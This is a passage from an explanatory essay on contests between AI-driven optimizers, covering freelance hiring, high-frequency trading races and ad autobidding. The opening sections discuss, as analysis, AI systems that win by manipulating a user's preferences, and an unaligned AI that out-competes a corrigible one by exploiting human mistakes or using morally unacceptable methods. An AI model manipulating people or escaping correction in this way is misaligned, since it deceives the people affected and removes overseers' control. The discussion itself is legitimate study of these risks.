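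If an AI aims at whatever its user, Paul, wants, a rival can win by changing what Paul wants, without having to outplay the AI. An AI with a fixed goal of its own doesn't have this weakness. Paul could protect himself by cutting off contact with the outside world, but most people would not want to live like that. Attack may also be easier to train than defence. An attacker can check whether the target now agrees or has bought the product, whereas a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a simple test for that. In ordinary business, a purchasing manager's AI may compare suppliers perfectly and still be of little use if one supplier's AI persuades the manager to choose that supplier anyway.

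Some values are also easier to sell than others. Finnveden's comment includes this among the failures: where people matter to the outcome, it helps to have values that are easy to argue for. Suppose A's message takes half as much money to get across as B's, so that A wins two times in three. If both sides then adopt an AI system that halves their costs, A still wins two times in three, and total effort rises from 67 to 133. Equal technology has preserved the advantage that A's message had from the start. (A later section takes up the evidence from election campaigns.)

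#### Wei Dai's objections

In a long exchange under the post, Wei Dai argued that people would struggle to match an unaligned AI even if they had solved technical alignment. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, which roughly means that it accepts correction and stays under its user's control. A corrigible AI has to defer to its user even when the user is mistaken, while an AI pursuing its own goal doesn't and can exploit other people's mistakes. One common mistake is failing to understand a complicated strategy, which the user may then never approve.

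Christiano replied that the aligned AI would look for good plans the same way its rival had, so it wouldn't have to watch the rival and copy it. Its instructions could be as broad as gaining resources while keeping the user in control of them. If the user expected other agents' resources to be more useful, the AI should go after those instead.

Wei Dai answered with an example from chess. Someone playing a superhuman program may know that the program is getting the better positions. But the only remedy is to hand every move to another program that plays purely to win, and then the person no longer decides anything.

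Christiano raised two further problems. The first is that some important decisions may have to be made early, as measured by the amount of computation done rather than by time elapsed. A plan to win the race first and decide what to do with the winnings later would then fail. The second is that an unaligned AI might use methods its rivals find morally unacceptable, perhaps because those rivals won't copy them. He was not sure this was possible, but a milder version is familiar in business, where an honest firm can't match a competitor whose sales depend on lying.

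The chess example applies less to narrow contests. A firm may be happy to let software make all its bids in an auction, because it cares about the profit and doesn't want to choose the bids itself. Matching should therefore be easiest where the score is simple and hardest where people want to keep using their own judgment.

### Repeated adaptation in Core War

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI adapts to a growing list of opponents. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place. The researchers used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory. A warrior wins by crashing the others and being the last one running.

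A language model wrote and revised the warriors, and the system kept the ones that performed best. In the first round, the system searched for a warrior that could beat a given opponent, and in each later round for one that could beat all the previous winners. Kumar and colleagues repeated the process 96 times with different starting opponents. They then measured how many of 317 human-written warriors each winner could beat or tie.

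They also trained specialists separately against each of 294 human-written warriors, which never changed. For 96% of these warriors, at least one specialist could win or tie, but the average specialist could do so against only 28%. It had learned little beyond how to beat its own opponent, which is the danger Trivedi and colleagues see in testing a system alone.

With more rounds, the winning warriors could handle a wider range of opponents. Winners from separate runs also developed more similar patterns of success and failure, although their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and the fitted curve implied that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

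Different starting points led towards similar behaviour, which gives some support to the idea that rivals who keep adapting end up evenly matched. But each new warrior trained against earlier winners that stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show how two sides would fare if both kept adapting at once.

Kumar and colleagues also looked for cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors, where one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. No warrior in such a cycle is the best, so the winner depends on which two meet. Training against up to ten previous winners produced 77% fewer cycles than training against only the latest one. A deployer that prepares only for its rival's newest system may therefore beat that system but lose to an older one.

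The later warriors were better at the game, though they did not necessarily do better against their latest rivals. This distinction matters for persuasion because two persuaders could both get better at persuading the public for years without either gaining on the other.

### Job applications

Hiring is a good place to look for a loss of merit because researchers can check whether the people hired do the work well. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they responded to the job, and estimated from click records how long each worker had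 spent applying.

After ChatGPT was released, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. The share of jobs that led to a hire barely changed, so each application's chance of success fell by more than half. This looks much like the adoption example, in which effort doubles and the prize stays the same. AI may not explain the whole rise, though, because the number of workers applying also grew by almost half.

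Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation (a measure of spread) more tailored than average helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By 2024, that figure had fallen to $14.85. Employers had been right to care about tailoring, since workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. But the average proposal took only about a minute and a half, so an AI tool didn't have to save much work to break the link between effort and tailoring. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored. Tailoring also stopped predicting five-star work.

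To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the written proposals. Employers could then see only prices and a few facts about each worker, such as country and reputation. Those facts explained about 3% of the differences in ability. Without the proposals, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

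Employers chose by price instead of by proposal, so the result wasn't random. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't easily undercut the others. Workers with both high ability and high costs did worst, and employers hired them 24% less often.

The combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%, much less than these changes suggest. Wages fell by 5%, which roughly compensated employers for hiring less able workers, and applicants no longer spent time on proposals. All these figures come from a simulation in which employers learn nothing from proposals. They are estimates of the effect of losing written signals alone, and nobody has observed such a market directly.

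In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com's introduction of an AI writing tool in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so some adopted it before their rivals. Access made cover letters more tailored. It also raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, although this estimate was not robust. Total interviewing and hiring showed no change, so any gain for these workers probably came at other applicants' expense.

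The link between tailoring and hearing back weakened by 52%, even for letters written without the tool, so workers who still tailored every letter by hand benefited less from it. Employers gave more weight to reputation scores, which are harder to fake but favour established workers over newcomers. Effort still had some value, since Cui and colleagues also found that workers who spent longer editing the AI's draft were more likely to get an offer.

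Other experiments have had similar results. Columbia Business School reports that generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that language models improve cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but don't lead to more interview invitations. When recruiters learned that applicants were using the models, they valued good letters written by people more.

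#### When AI also reads the applications

The employers in these studies were people. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) used AI on both sides. Eleven language models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the same models scored the applications. Some models' letters consistently scored higher than others', even for the same candidate and job. Letters from two small models that anyone can run free on a laptop scored lowest.

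The researchers then asked how often the choice of model let weaker candidates overtake stronger ones. They ranked each group of 50 by CV alone and split it in half. When everyone used the same model, adding the letters pushed about two of the top 25 candidates out of the top half, which Pagan and colleagues attribute to noise in the scoring. In the worst combination, where the stronger candidates used one of the small free models and the weaker ones used a model whose letters scored higher, almost two more fell out of the top half.

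Chance and the choice of writing tool did about equal damage in that combination. Having every applicant use the same model would remove the damage from tool choice but not the damage from chance. The ranking still mostly followed merit. When the evaluators could see the CV as well as the letter, the largest average advantage for any writing model fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. However, the candidates had not applied for these jobs, and no human recruiter checked who was stronger.

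Applicants can't easily tell which model to use. Pagan and colleagues found that letters by GPT-4o-mini scored well above those by its successor, GPT-5-mini, when the evaluators saw only the letter, but GPT-5-mini scored higher when they also saw the CV. The best choice also depends on which model the employer uses. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common to test whether models prefer their own résumés. According to Pagan and colleagues, using the same model as the evaluator raised a candidate's chance of making the shortlist by 23–60%. Applicants who don't know which model the employer uses can get that advantage only by luck, even though the software's preference is consistent.

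### Public comments

Government agencies often ask for public comments before they change a rule, and campaigners were flooding agencies with automated text well before ChatGPT. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on internet regulation. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* recounts that broadband companies organised millions of fraudulent comments against regulation, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour of it. Both sides used software that was primitive by current standards.

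Sending many comments used to have limited value, because officials could set aside general comments and concentrate on specific ones. AI makes specific comments easy to produce too. According to an estimate from 2025, people were already using AI for about one in five of the comments they sent to another American agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Agencies have begun to use AI to sort and answer what they receive, and according to the essay, any advantage that one side gains is likely to be temporary.

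Making regulatory comments easier to write doesn't necessarily do the same harm as making proposals easier to write did on Freelancer.com, where employers could learn something about a worker from the effort put into a proposal. The effort put into a detailed comment on a regulation may depend more on who has spare time or paid staff than on who is right. According to the essay, most people don't have time to learn the specifics of a rule, and AI could help them make a point that officials would otherwise never hear. But they lose that benefit if officials use AI to dismiss comments instead of considering them, because good arguments are then dismissed along with bad ones submitted a million times.

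## High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms use automated systems that can place or cancel an order within millionths of a second. Several firms' systems often spot the same trade at the same moment, and the exchange's computers record which message arrived first and by how much. These records make it possible to measure how close the rivals are, what the winner gets and how much other people pay, all of which are guesswork in most contests between optimizers.

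### How a quote goes stale

Dealers on a stock exchange keep two offers open, one to buy a share and one at a slightly higher price to sell it. These offers are quotes, and the gap between them is the spread. Suppose a share is worth £5.00, and a dealer in London offers to buy it at £4.98 and sell it at £5.02. A race can then develop as follows:

1. The price of a contract tied to a share index jumps in Chicago. The London share usually moves with the index, so it is now worth £5.10.
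2. The dealer's offer to sell at £5.02 is still open. It has become stale.
3. Fast firms see the Chicago price and send orders to buy at £5.02, while the dealer sends a message to cancel the offer.
4. The exchange handles these messages one at a time. If a buy order arrives first, its sender gains 8p a share at the dealer's expense. If the cancellation arrives first, the buyers get nothing.

Latency is the delay before a message arrives. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) describe latency arbitrage, or sniping, as an opportunity so mechanical and obvious that capturing it is mainly a contest in speed. It can arise between any two prices that move together, such as those of a fund and the shares it holds, but the simplest case is one share that trades in several places. American shares traded on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues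 when they wrote, so a price change on one could start a race on all the others.

Traders usually profit by knowing something that others don't, but high-frequency traders can profit from news that everyone sees. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explained why in 2015. Exchanges treat time as continuous and process messages one at a time, so even if ten firms receive the news at the same instant and respond with identical equipment, one of them has to come first.

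A lead of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) wins as surely as a lead of one second. In Tullock contest terms, decisiveness is very high. A firm that is level with its rivals can therefore gain a lot by becoming very slightly faster, and once they catch up, it can gain as much again from the next improvement, so the incentive to get faster remains at any speed.

### Why ordinary investors pay

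Dealers expect to lose money on stale quotes, so they include that expected loss in their prices. Aquilina and colleagues use a model in which a dealer's income from ordinary investors has to cover its losses when the price jumps. A jump can follow public news, which starts a race, or private news, when a better-informed trader buys or sells before the dealer knows why.

Suppose that in an average hour 16 investors each trade one share with our dealer, and the share's value jumps by 10p four times, once on public news and three times on private news. The dealer earns 2p from each investor, or 32p. It loses 8p on each jump, which also comes to 32p, so it breaks even. If it moved its quotes closer to £5.00, it would lose money.

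Now suppose nobody could snipe after public news. The dealer would lose money on only three jumps an hour, and competition between dealers would bring the 2p down to about 1.6p. Investors would pay about a fifth less to trade. (These numbers are invented.)

Faster dealers would not bring investors this saving. Suppose the dealer is one of five equally fast firms, so it cancels in time in one race out of five. It now makes a profit of 1.6p an hour at the old prices. If it switched from dealing to sniping, it would win 8p in one race out of five, which is also 1.6p an hour. It therefore has no reason to accept less for dealing, and the spread stays where it was.

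### Faster races for the same profit

Budish, Cramton and Shim studied two investments that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract, an agreement to trade later at a price fixed now, and the other is a fund that holds the companies' shares. Their prices move together over longer periods, but not from one millisecond to the next.

According to the Richmond Fed, the median arbitrage opportunity between the two lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the opportunities remained just as profitable. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

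Competition does not reduce the profit, because faster rivals shorten the time a quote stays stale without changing how far the price has jumped. In the example above, the winner gains 8p a share whether the stale quote lasts 97 milliseconds or 7, and the number of opportunities depends on how often prices jump. As with the rivals in the payoff table, none of the firms gains when they all speed up.

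The public gets accurate prices 90 milliseconds sooner. That could matter a little to other automated traders, but a pension saver or a company raising money probably couldn't do anything with the difference.

Reaching these speeds takes a lot of equipment. Aquilina and colleagues list microwave links between financial centres, undersea fibre-optic cables, trading programs built into hardware, and property next to exchanges or even on their roofs. They suggest that skilled people may be the most important input. In 2021 there were reports of a plan for dedicated satellite links between North America, Europe and Asia.

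### Seeing the losers

The $75 million covers a single trade. Estimating the total for a whole market was difficult because the usual data contain only orders that changed something. If five firms try to snipe a quote and one succeeds, the data show one ordinary trade.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three researchers worked, used its legal powers to get the missing records from the London Stock Exchange. These included every message to and from the exchange about the large companies in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in 2015. When an attempt to buy or cancel failed, the exchange sent back a message reporting it, so Aquilina and colleagues could identify the losers as well as the winners.

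"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" counts a race when at least two participants act on the same share at the same price, at least one of them is trying to trade, and some succeed while others fail. The messages must also arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The limit is the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, plus the fastest reaction observed, 29 microseconds, up to a maximum of 500 microseconds.

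FTSE 100 shares had an average of 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have fallen within even the longest time limit. In the most common type of race, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of the money traded.

A few closely matched firms dominated the races. Six firms won 82% of them and also had more than 80% of the losses. The most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in 18%, while the second won 18% and was the first loser in 27%. About 4% of the time, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed their order, so the winner was effectively decided by chance.

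#### Who lost money, and how much

The average race was worth about £2, and around a fifth lost money for the winner when measured a second later. Winners' profits came from whoever had left the stale quote. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the quotes that traders hit in races but hit only about 20% themselves. Four of the top six took about five times as much in races as they supplied.

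Dealers lost 1.8 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on trades in races and made 0.2 on their other trades. Speed gave dealers little protection, since the six fastest firms lost 1.7 basis points when rivals traded against their quotes and the slower firms lost 1.9.

Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races, which is about 50p on a £10,000 trade. But trading cost only just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that removing latency arbitrage would cut that cost by 17%.

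*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), which reviews this research, describes the half basis point as a third of the cost of trading, but the two numbers come from different measures. Prices moved by about 5 basis points in the average race, and across all trading these movements came to about a third of the spread. But a sniper pays the dealer's margin of about 3 basis points to trade, so it keeps only about 2 of the 5. The 17% figure accounts for that payment, so it is the better guide to what investors would save.

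These results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. With a limit of 50 microseconds, the saving falls to 7%, and with a limit of 3 milliseconds, it rises to 42%. The longer limit includes races between less advanced firms, but makes it harder to be sure that the second trader wasn't responding to the first.

The data are also more than ten years old, and few other markets have released the necessary records. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds that orders at CME, the large Chicago futures exchange, often arrive within a few microseconds of each other. Races like those in London are the leading explanation, but the exchange's public data leave out failed attempts, so other explanations remain possible, such as one trader reacting to another or the exchange's own systems bunching orders.

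### Profit is not the same as waste

Aquilina and colleagues estimate the profits at stake at about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom. Applying the London rate to trading elsewhere, they estimate about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for 2018. The global estimate does not account for differences between countries' markets and excludes bonds, currencies, options and futures, where there may be many more races.

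The firms that win races gain the $5 billion from dealers and, through wider spreads, from investors. Nobody has measured how much those firms spend to win it.

Suppose the firms spend $4 billion of the $5 billion they take from investors on equipment and staff. Investors are $5 billion worse off and the firms are $1 billion better off, so society has lost $4 billion. Adding the investors' $5 billion to the firms' $4 billion would count the $4 billion twice. If $1 billion of the firms' spending is profit for an exchange, that part is also a transfer, and society's loss falls to $3 billion, though investors still pay $5 billion. If wider spreads discourage people from making trades that would have benefited them, that is a further loss, which the $5 billion doesn't include.

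As a rough theoretical estimate, six equal rivals in a Tullock contest with *r* = 1 would together spend five sixths of the prize, or £50 million of the £60 million at stake in Britain. Actual races are more decisive than this model assumes, which suggests higher spending. But a firm can use the same cables and staff for other kinds of trading, so it would be wrong to attribute their whole cost to latency arbitrage.

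### The flash crash of May 2010

Within 36 minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by about 9% and recovered almost completely (Chiodo and Müller, 2025, *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*). Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated and published their findings that autumn.

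Economic news from Europe had worried investors all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. An investment firm then used an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth more than $4 billion. High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated a net 3,300 or so contracts, but between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000. The combined selling pushed the price down by about 3%. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold shares against them, which spread the fall to the stock market.

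Soon afterwards, the fast traders began buying from and selling to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official figures for the 14 seconds after 2:45:13. High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, or about one for every 135 they traded.

Trading volume in those seconds would have looked heavy, but the fast traders were absorbing almost none of the selling. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. It is an example of activity that nearly cancels out, but it isn't a latency race, and it doesn't show that the fast traders caused the crash. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Chiodo and Müller also partly blame a trader who placed large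 orders that he intended to cancel.

### Automation made trading cheaper

Defenders of high-frequency trading point out that investors pay much less to trade than they did when people shouted orders across a trading floor. One industry lobbyist called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". The journalist Michael Lewis called the market "rigged" in *Flash Boys*, his 2014 book about these firms. Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both views. Half a basis point matters little to households planning for retirement, but a 17% saving would matter to large investors, and a handful of firms profit from the present arrangement.

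They also agree that computers made trading cheaper. But most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, largely before the race from 97 milliseconds down to 7. The early savings are therefore weak evidence that the later gains in speed were useful, though the timing doesn't prove they were useless.

According to research by Menkveld and Zoican, summarized in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, a faster exchange lets a dealer update stale quotes sooner but also exposes it to more sniping. The spread widens only if news arrives often compared with how often ordinary investors trade. A faster exchange might therefore benefit a quiet share but harm a volatile one.

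The savings from automation also don't depend on continuous trading. An exchange could keep the computers and change the rule that rewards whichever one's order arrives first.

### Replacing the race with an auction

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval and then executes all trades at the single price where supply equals demand. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that orders within a batch get no priority for arriving early. If there are too many orders at the final price, the exchange divides the available quantity among them proportionally.

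Periodic auctions protect the dealer because a small speed advantage rarely matters in them. Suppose an auction takes place every 100 milliseconds, and the fastest sniper is 10 microseconds quicker than the dealer. The sniper gets its order in and the dealer fails to cancel in time only if the news arrives during one particular 10-microsecond stretch between auctions, which happens for one price jump in 10,000.

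If the dealer is still caught with an outdated offer, the snipers have to bid against each other. Say the dealer is offering 1,000 shares at £5.02, their value has risen to £5.10, and five firms each want all 1,000. A firm that bids £5.03 can lose to one that bids £5.04, and so on until the dealer sells at close to £5.10. Firms compete on price instead of speed, which benefits the dealer and, through narrower spreads, investors.

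Trading at intervals would not be enough without the auction. The Ethereum blockchain, a public computer network on which people trade digital assets, already processes trades in blocks every twelve seconds. Many of the quotes come from automated market makers, programs that set prices by formula. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites research by Milionis and colleagues showing that the people who fund these programs lose less when blocks come faster. Longer intervals leave these quotes stale for longer, and grouping trades into blocks does not by itself force the snipers to bid the price up.

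#### Speed bumps

Another approach is a speed bump, which delays incoming orders by a fixed amount. The delay at IEX, an American exchange, is 350 microseconds. An equal delay doesn't change which of two traders comes first, so it protects a quote only if the exchange can update the quote's price while the incoming orders wait.

Some exchanges have proposed delaying only the orders that would trade against existing quotes, as the Chicago Stock Exchange did in 2016. If a sniper reacts in 10 microseconds and the dealer in 200, a 350-microsecond delay lets the dealer cancel its quote in time without matching the sniper's speed. But the dealer could also use the delay to withdraw its quote when an ordinary investor is trying to trade. Aquilina and colleagues note that regulators have ruled on several such proposals without reaching a broad consensus.

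#### How good is the evidence?

The 17% saving is an estimate based on London data and a model of how dealers set prices, not a result observed when a large exchange switched to batch auctions. The model also assumes that prices can move by any amount. Where exchanges require prices to move in fixed steps, some of the benefit may appear as larger quantities on offer instead of a narrower spread.

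Other models partly support the proposal. Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2020), in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, find that batch auctions reduce the profits that fast traders make from their information. In their model, faster trading is still useful because it brings more snipers into each auction and makes them compete harder. Longer intervals between auctions and faster trading can therefore have the same effect. Wah and Wellman find that bringing many orders together at one time produces a gain beyond the one from ending latency arbitrage.

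If the interval is very short, a small lead in speed matters again, but a long interval makes investors wait. A reform at one exchange can also shift the problem elsewhere. In a model by Brolley and Cimon, a delay at one exchange concentrates informed traders at the faster one, where dealers then face more of the risk.

### Why most exchanges still trade continuously

Agreeing to slow down would be one form of coordinated restraint, but an exchange can change the rules without the racing firms' agreement. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why exchanges have little reason to do so. Competition keeps trading fees low, so exchanges make their profits by selling speed, through products such as direct data feeds and co-location (space for a trader's computers beside the exchange's own). In an earlier version of the paper, Budish and colleagues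 called these products "arms for the high-frequency trading arms race".

An exchange that moved to batch auctions would make the speed products it sells less valuable. It might win customers at first, but if the new design succeeded, other exchanges could copy it. The first exchange would then have lost its income from speed without gaining a lasting advantage. Budish and colleagues find that an inefficient design can survive for this reason even when a better one is available. The fast firms that win the races also have an interest in keeping the current design.

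By late 2026, auctions were running alongside continuous trading but had not replaced it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports that several European venues run periodic auctions, including Cboe Europe and Deutsche Börse's Xetra. These auctions grew after the European Union set new limits on dark trading, in which traders don't display their orders, so some of the growth may have come from traders who wanted another private way to deal rather than an escape from speed races. The growth was large enough for the European Securities and Markets Authority to review how these auctions affect prices.

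*Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) mentions OneChronos as a recent trading system built around auctions. Investors who use such a system can avoid the speed race on those trades. But as long as dealers also post quotes on continuous exchanges, those quotes can go stale, and fast firms still have a reason to reach them first.

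## Advertising auctions and competition to be recommended by AI

Batch auctions would make trading firms compete on price instead of speed, as online advertisers already do. When someone searches the web, advertisers bid for space on the results page, and an auction picks the winners before the page appears. Software has made most of these bids for years. *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (2023) cites a 2020 figure that automated bidding handled more than 80% of online advertising traffic.

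### How software turns a budget into a bid

*Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) describes a typical arrangement, in which an advertiser asks for as many sales as possible within a budget and a minimum return on its spending. For a shoe shop, it might work like this:

1. The shop sets a budget of £1,000 a day and asks for at least £4 of sales for every £1 it spends on ads.
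2. Someone searches for running shoes. The software estimates that this person has a 5% chance of buying after a click, and that the average purchase is £80. A click should therefore bring in £4 of sales, so the shop can pay £1 for it and still meet its target.
3. The software multiplies that £1 by a number that it applies to all the shop's bids. If the shop has been beating its target, the multiplier might be 1.2, which makes the bid £1.20. If the return is too low or the budget is running out, the multiplier falls.
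4. The platform ranks the bids, shows the winning ads and charges the shop if the person clicks.

The shop never sees the individual auctions. Its rivals probably use the same kind of software, so each bidding agent responds to prices other agents have set.

### Two rivals and one click

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose A and B sell equivalent products, and each makes a profit of 10 from a customer who clicks on its ad. Each does best by bidding exactly 10. If A bid 8 and B bid 9, A would lose a customer it could have won for 9. If A bid 12 and B bid 11, A would pay 11 for a customer worth 10.

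If a customer is worth 10 to each of two rivals, A and B, both bid 10, the winner pays 10, and neither makes any profit. If neither advertised, customers would find them through the free search results, and each would make 5 per customer on average. But if only A advertised, it could win every customer for the platform's minimum price. When both advertise, one makes a profit only if a customer is worth more to it than to its rival. For example, if a customer is worth 11 to A and 10 to B, A wins, pays 10 and keeps 1.

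This resembles the all-pay auction, where equal rivals together also spend the full value of the prize on average. But here the loser pays nothing, and the 10 is a transfer to the platform, so it isn't a cost to society.

The real costs are what both rivals spend on people to write and test ads and on computing to run the campaigns. The loser doesn't get this money back, so this part of the rivalry is a contest in the usual sense. If each rival spends 1 per customer this way, together they use up 2 in resources and both make a loss. Eventually, one of them has to leave the market or both have to raise their prices.

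Higher prices may not help the rivals much. Suppose both raise their price by 2 and customers still buy. A click is now worth 12 to each rival, so they bid 12 and the extra 2 goes to the platform. This is again a transfer, this time from customers. But if the higher price stops some people from buying, they lose something that nobody else gains.

The auction also affects people who never buy anything. They spend time looking past ads to find what they wanted, and platforms collect data about them to predict who will buy. In *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, a survey of a century of research, Bagwell (2003) compares ads that people dislike and can't avoid, such as one on a passing bus, to pollution, since the market may produce too much of both. When people can choose whether to see ads, they may get something in return, such as a free television programme or, today, a free search engine.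 Some of the platform's revenue pays for services like these, so not all of its spending on attracting users is waste.

### How much value automated bidding can lose

Economists call an ad auction efficient when each slot goes to the advertiser that values it most. The price of anarchy is the best possible total value divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In 2019, Aggarwal and colleagues proved that when all advertisers use automated bidding in second-price auctions, this ratio is at most 2, so even the worst equilibrium delivers at least half the best possible value.

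*Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each agent maximizes the total value of the slots it wins, subject to a minimum average return. It also assumes that each agent knows what each slot is worth to its advertiser and applies one multiplier to all its bids, and that the agents have reached an equilibrium.

An example shows how half the value can disappear. Slot 1 is worth 100 to advertiser A and nothing to advertiser B, while slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 100 to B. Each advertiser wants to get at least as much value as it spends. The best allocation gives slot 1 to A and slot 2 to B, for a total value of 200.

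But nobody bids against A for slot 1, so A gets it free. Its agent can now spend 100 and still meet the target. Since its only instruction is to win as much value as it can, it raises its multiplier to 200 and bids 200 for slot 2. B bids 100 and loses. A pays 100 for a slot worth 1 to A, but still meets its target because it has received a total value of 101 for 100. B can't outbid A, because it would have to pay 200 for a slot worth 100 to B. The total value is 101 instead of 200.

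The outcome can't be much worse than this. An agent has no reason to bid less than a slot is worth to its advertiser, so when the advertiser that values a slot most doesn't get it, the winner pays at least that advertiser's value. The total value of the misplaced slots to the advertisers that value them most therefore can't exceed what all advertisers pay. Because all advertisers meet their targets, they pay no more than the value they receive, so the misplaced slots are worth at most the total value received. The correctly placed slots are also worth at most that much, so the best possible total is at most twice the actual one.

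A shop owner who cared about profit would not pay 100 for a slot worth 1. In this example, A could prevent this by telling its agent to demand a return of 2 instead of 1. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) notes that advertisers often have a reason to misstate their goals to their agents in this way. The platform has less reason to prevent the bad allocation, since it earns 100 from it and about 1 from the good one.

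#### Can a platform find a better equilibrium?

Anagnostides and colleagues call the factor of 2 "hardly reassuring" in an industry whose worldwide revenue passed $1 trillion in 2024. The same bidders may have several equilibria, some much better than others, so a platform might try to steer the agents towards a good one. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium even slightly better than the guaranteed half is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result concerns the hardest cases, and real auctions may be easier.

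If the platform can estimate what slots are worth, it can improve the outcome by setting minimum prices. In the example, if slot 1 had a minimum price of 50, A could no longer afford to outbid B for slot 2. But if the platform knows only that values are no more than twice its estimates, it is still NP-hard to reliably find an equilibrium with more than three quarters of the best equilibrium's value.

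The possible loss also depends on the type of auction. According to *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026), the bound of 2 also holds for first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids. In the generalized second-price auction, where several ads appear and each advertiser pays the next bid below its own, there may be no limit to the loss if agents don't use a single multiplier. *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (2022) shows that choosing the winner partly at random can improve on the guarantee of one half.

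Real bidding agents may never settle into an equilibrium. Even so, Gaitonde and colleagues showed in 2023 that agents using certain simple learning rules achieve at least half the possible value while their bids keep changing.

All these results count only value to advertisers. If A and B sell equivalent products, winning the customer is worth 10 to either, but the customer gains nothing from buying from one instead of the other. An auction could give every slot to the advertiser that values it most and still only move customers between equally good sellers. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to measure what customers would have done without the ads.

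### Paying for customers who were coming anyway

Someone who searches for a company's name probably intends to visit its website, but the company can still buy an ad above its own free link. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) report large field experiments at eBay in which ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. The returns on paid search as a whole were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested, because people who click on an ad often already wanted to buy.

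A smaller company may have more to gain, particularly if rivals are bidding on its name. Chicago Booth's *How Do You Get People to Pay to Use a Mobile App?* gives the example of the clothing shop Ann Taylor bidding on searches for Macy's, a department store. Ann Taylor's ad can take some of the clicks and push Macy's free link further down the page.

Simonov, Nosko and Rao (2018), in *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search*, ran experiments on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with data from thousands of brands. When no rivals were advertising, a brand's ad on its own name raised its traffic by 1–4%, and by less for larger brands. Those extra visits were expensive. For example, if 1,000 people search for a brand and 500 of them click its ad at 10p each, the brand pays £50. If the ad brings in only 20 more visitors than the free link would have, each extra visitor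 costs £2.50.

When rivals advertised, they took 1–5% of the brand's clicks if its own ad was in the top position. Brands that faced rivals but chose not to advertise lost 18–42% of their clicks. This comparison may exaggerate the value of defensive advertising, because brands that choose not to advertise may differ from those that do.

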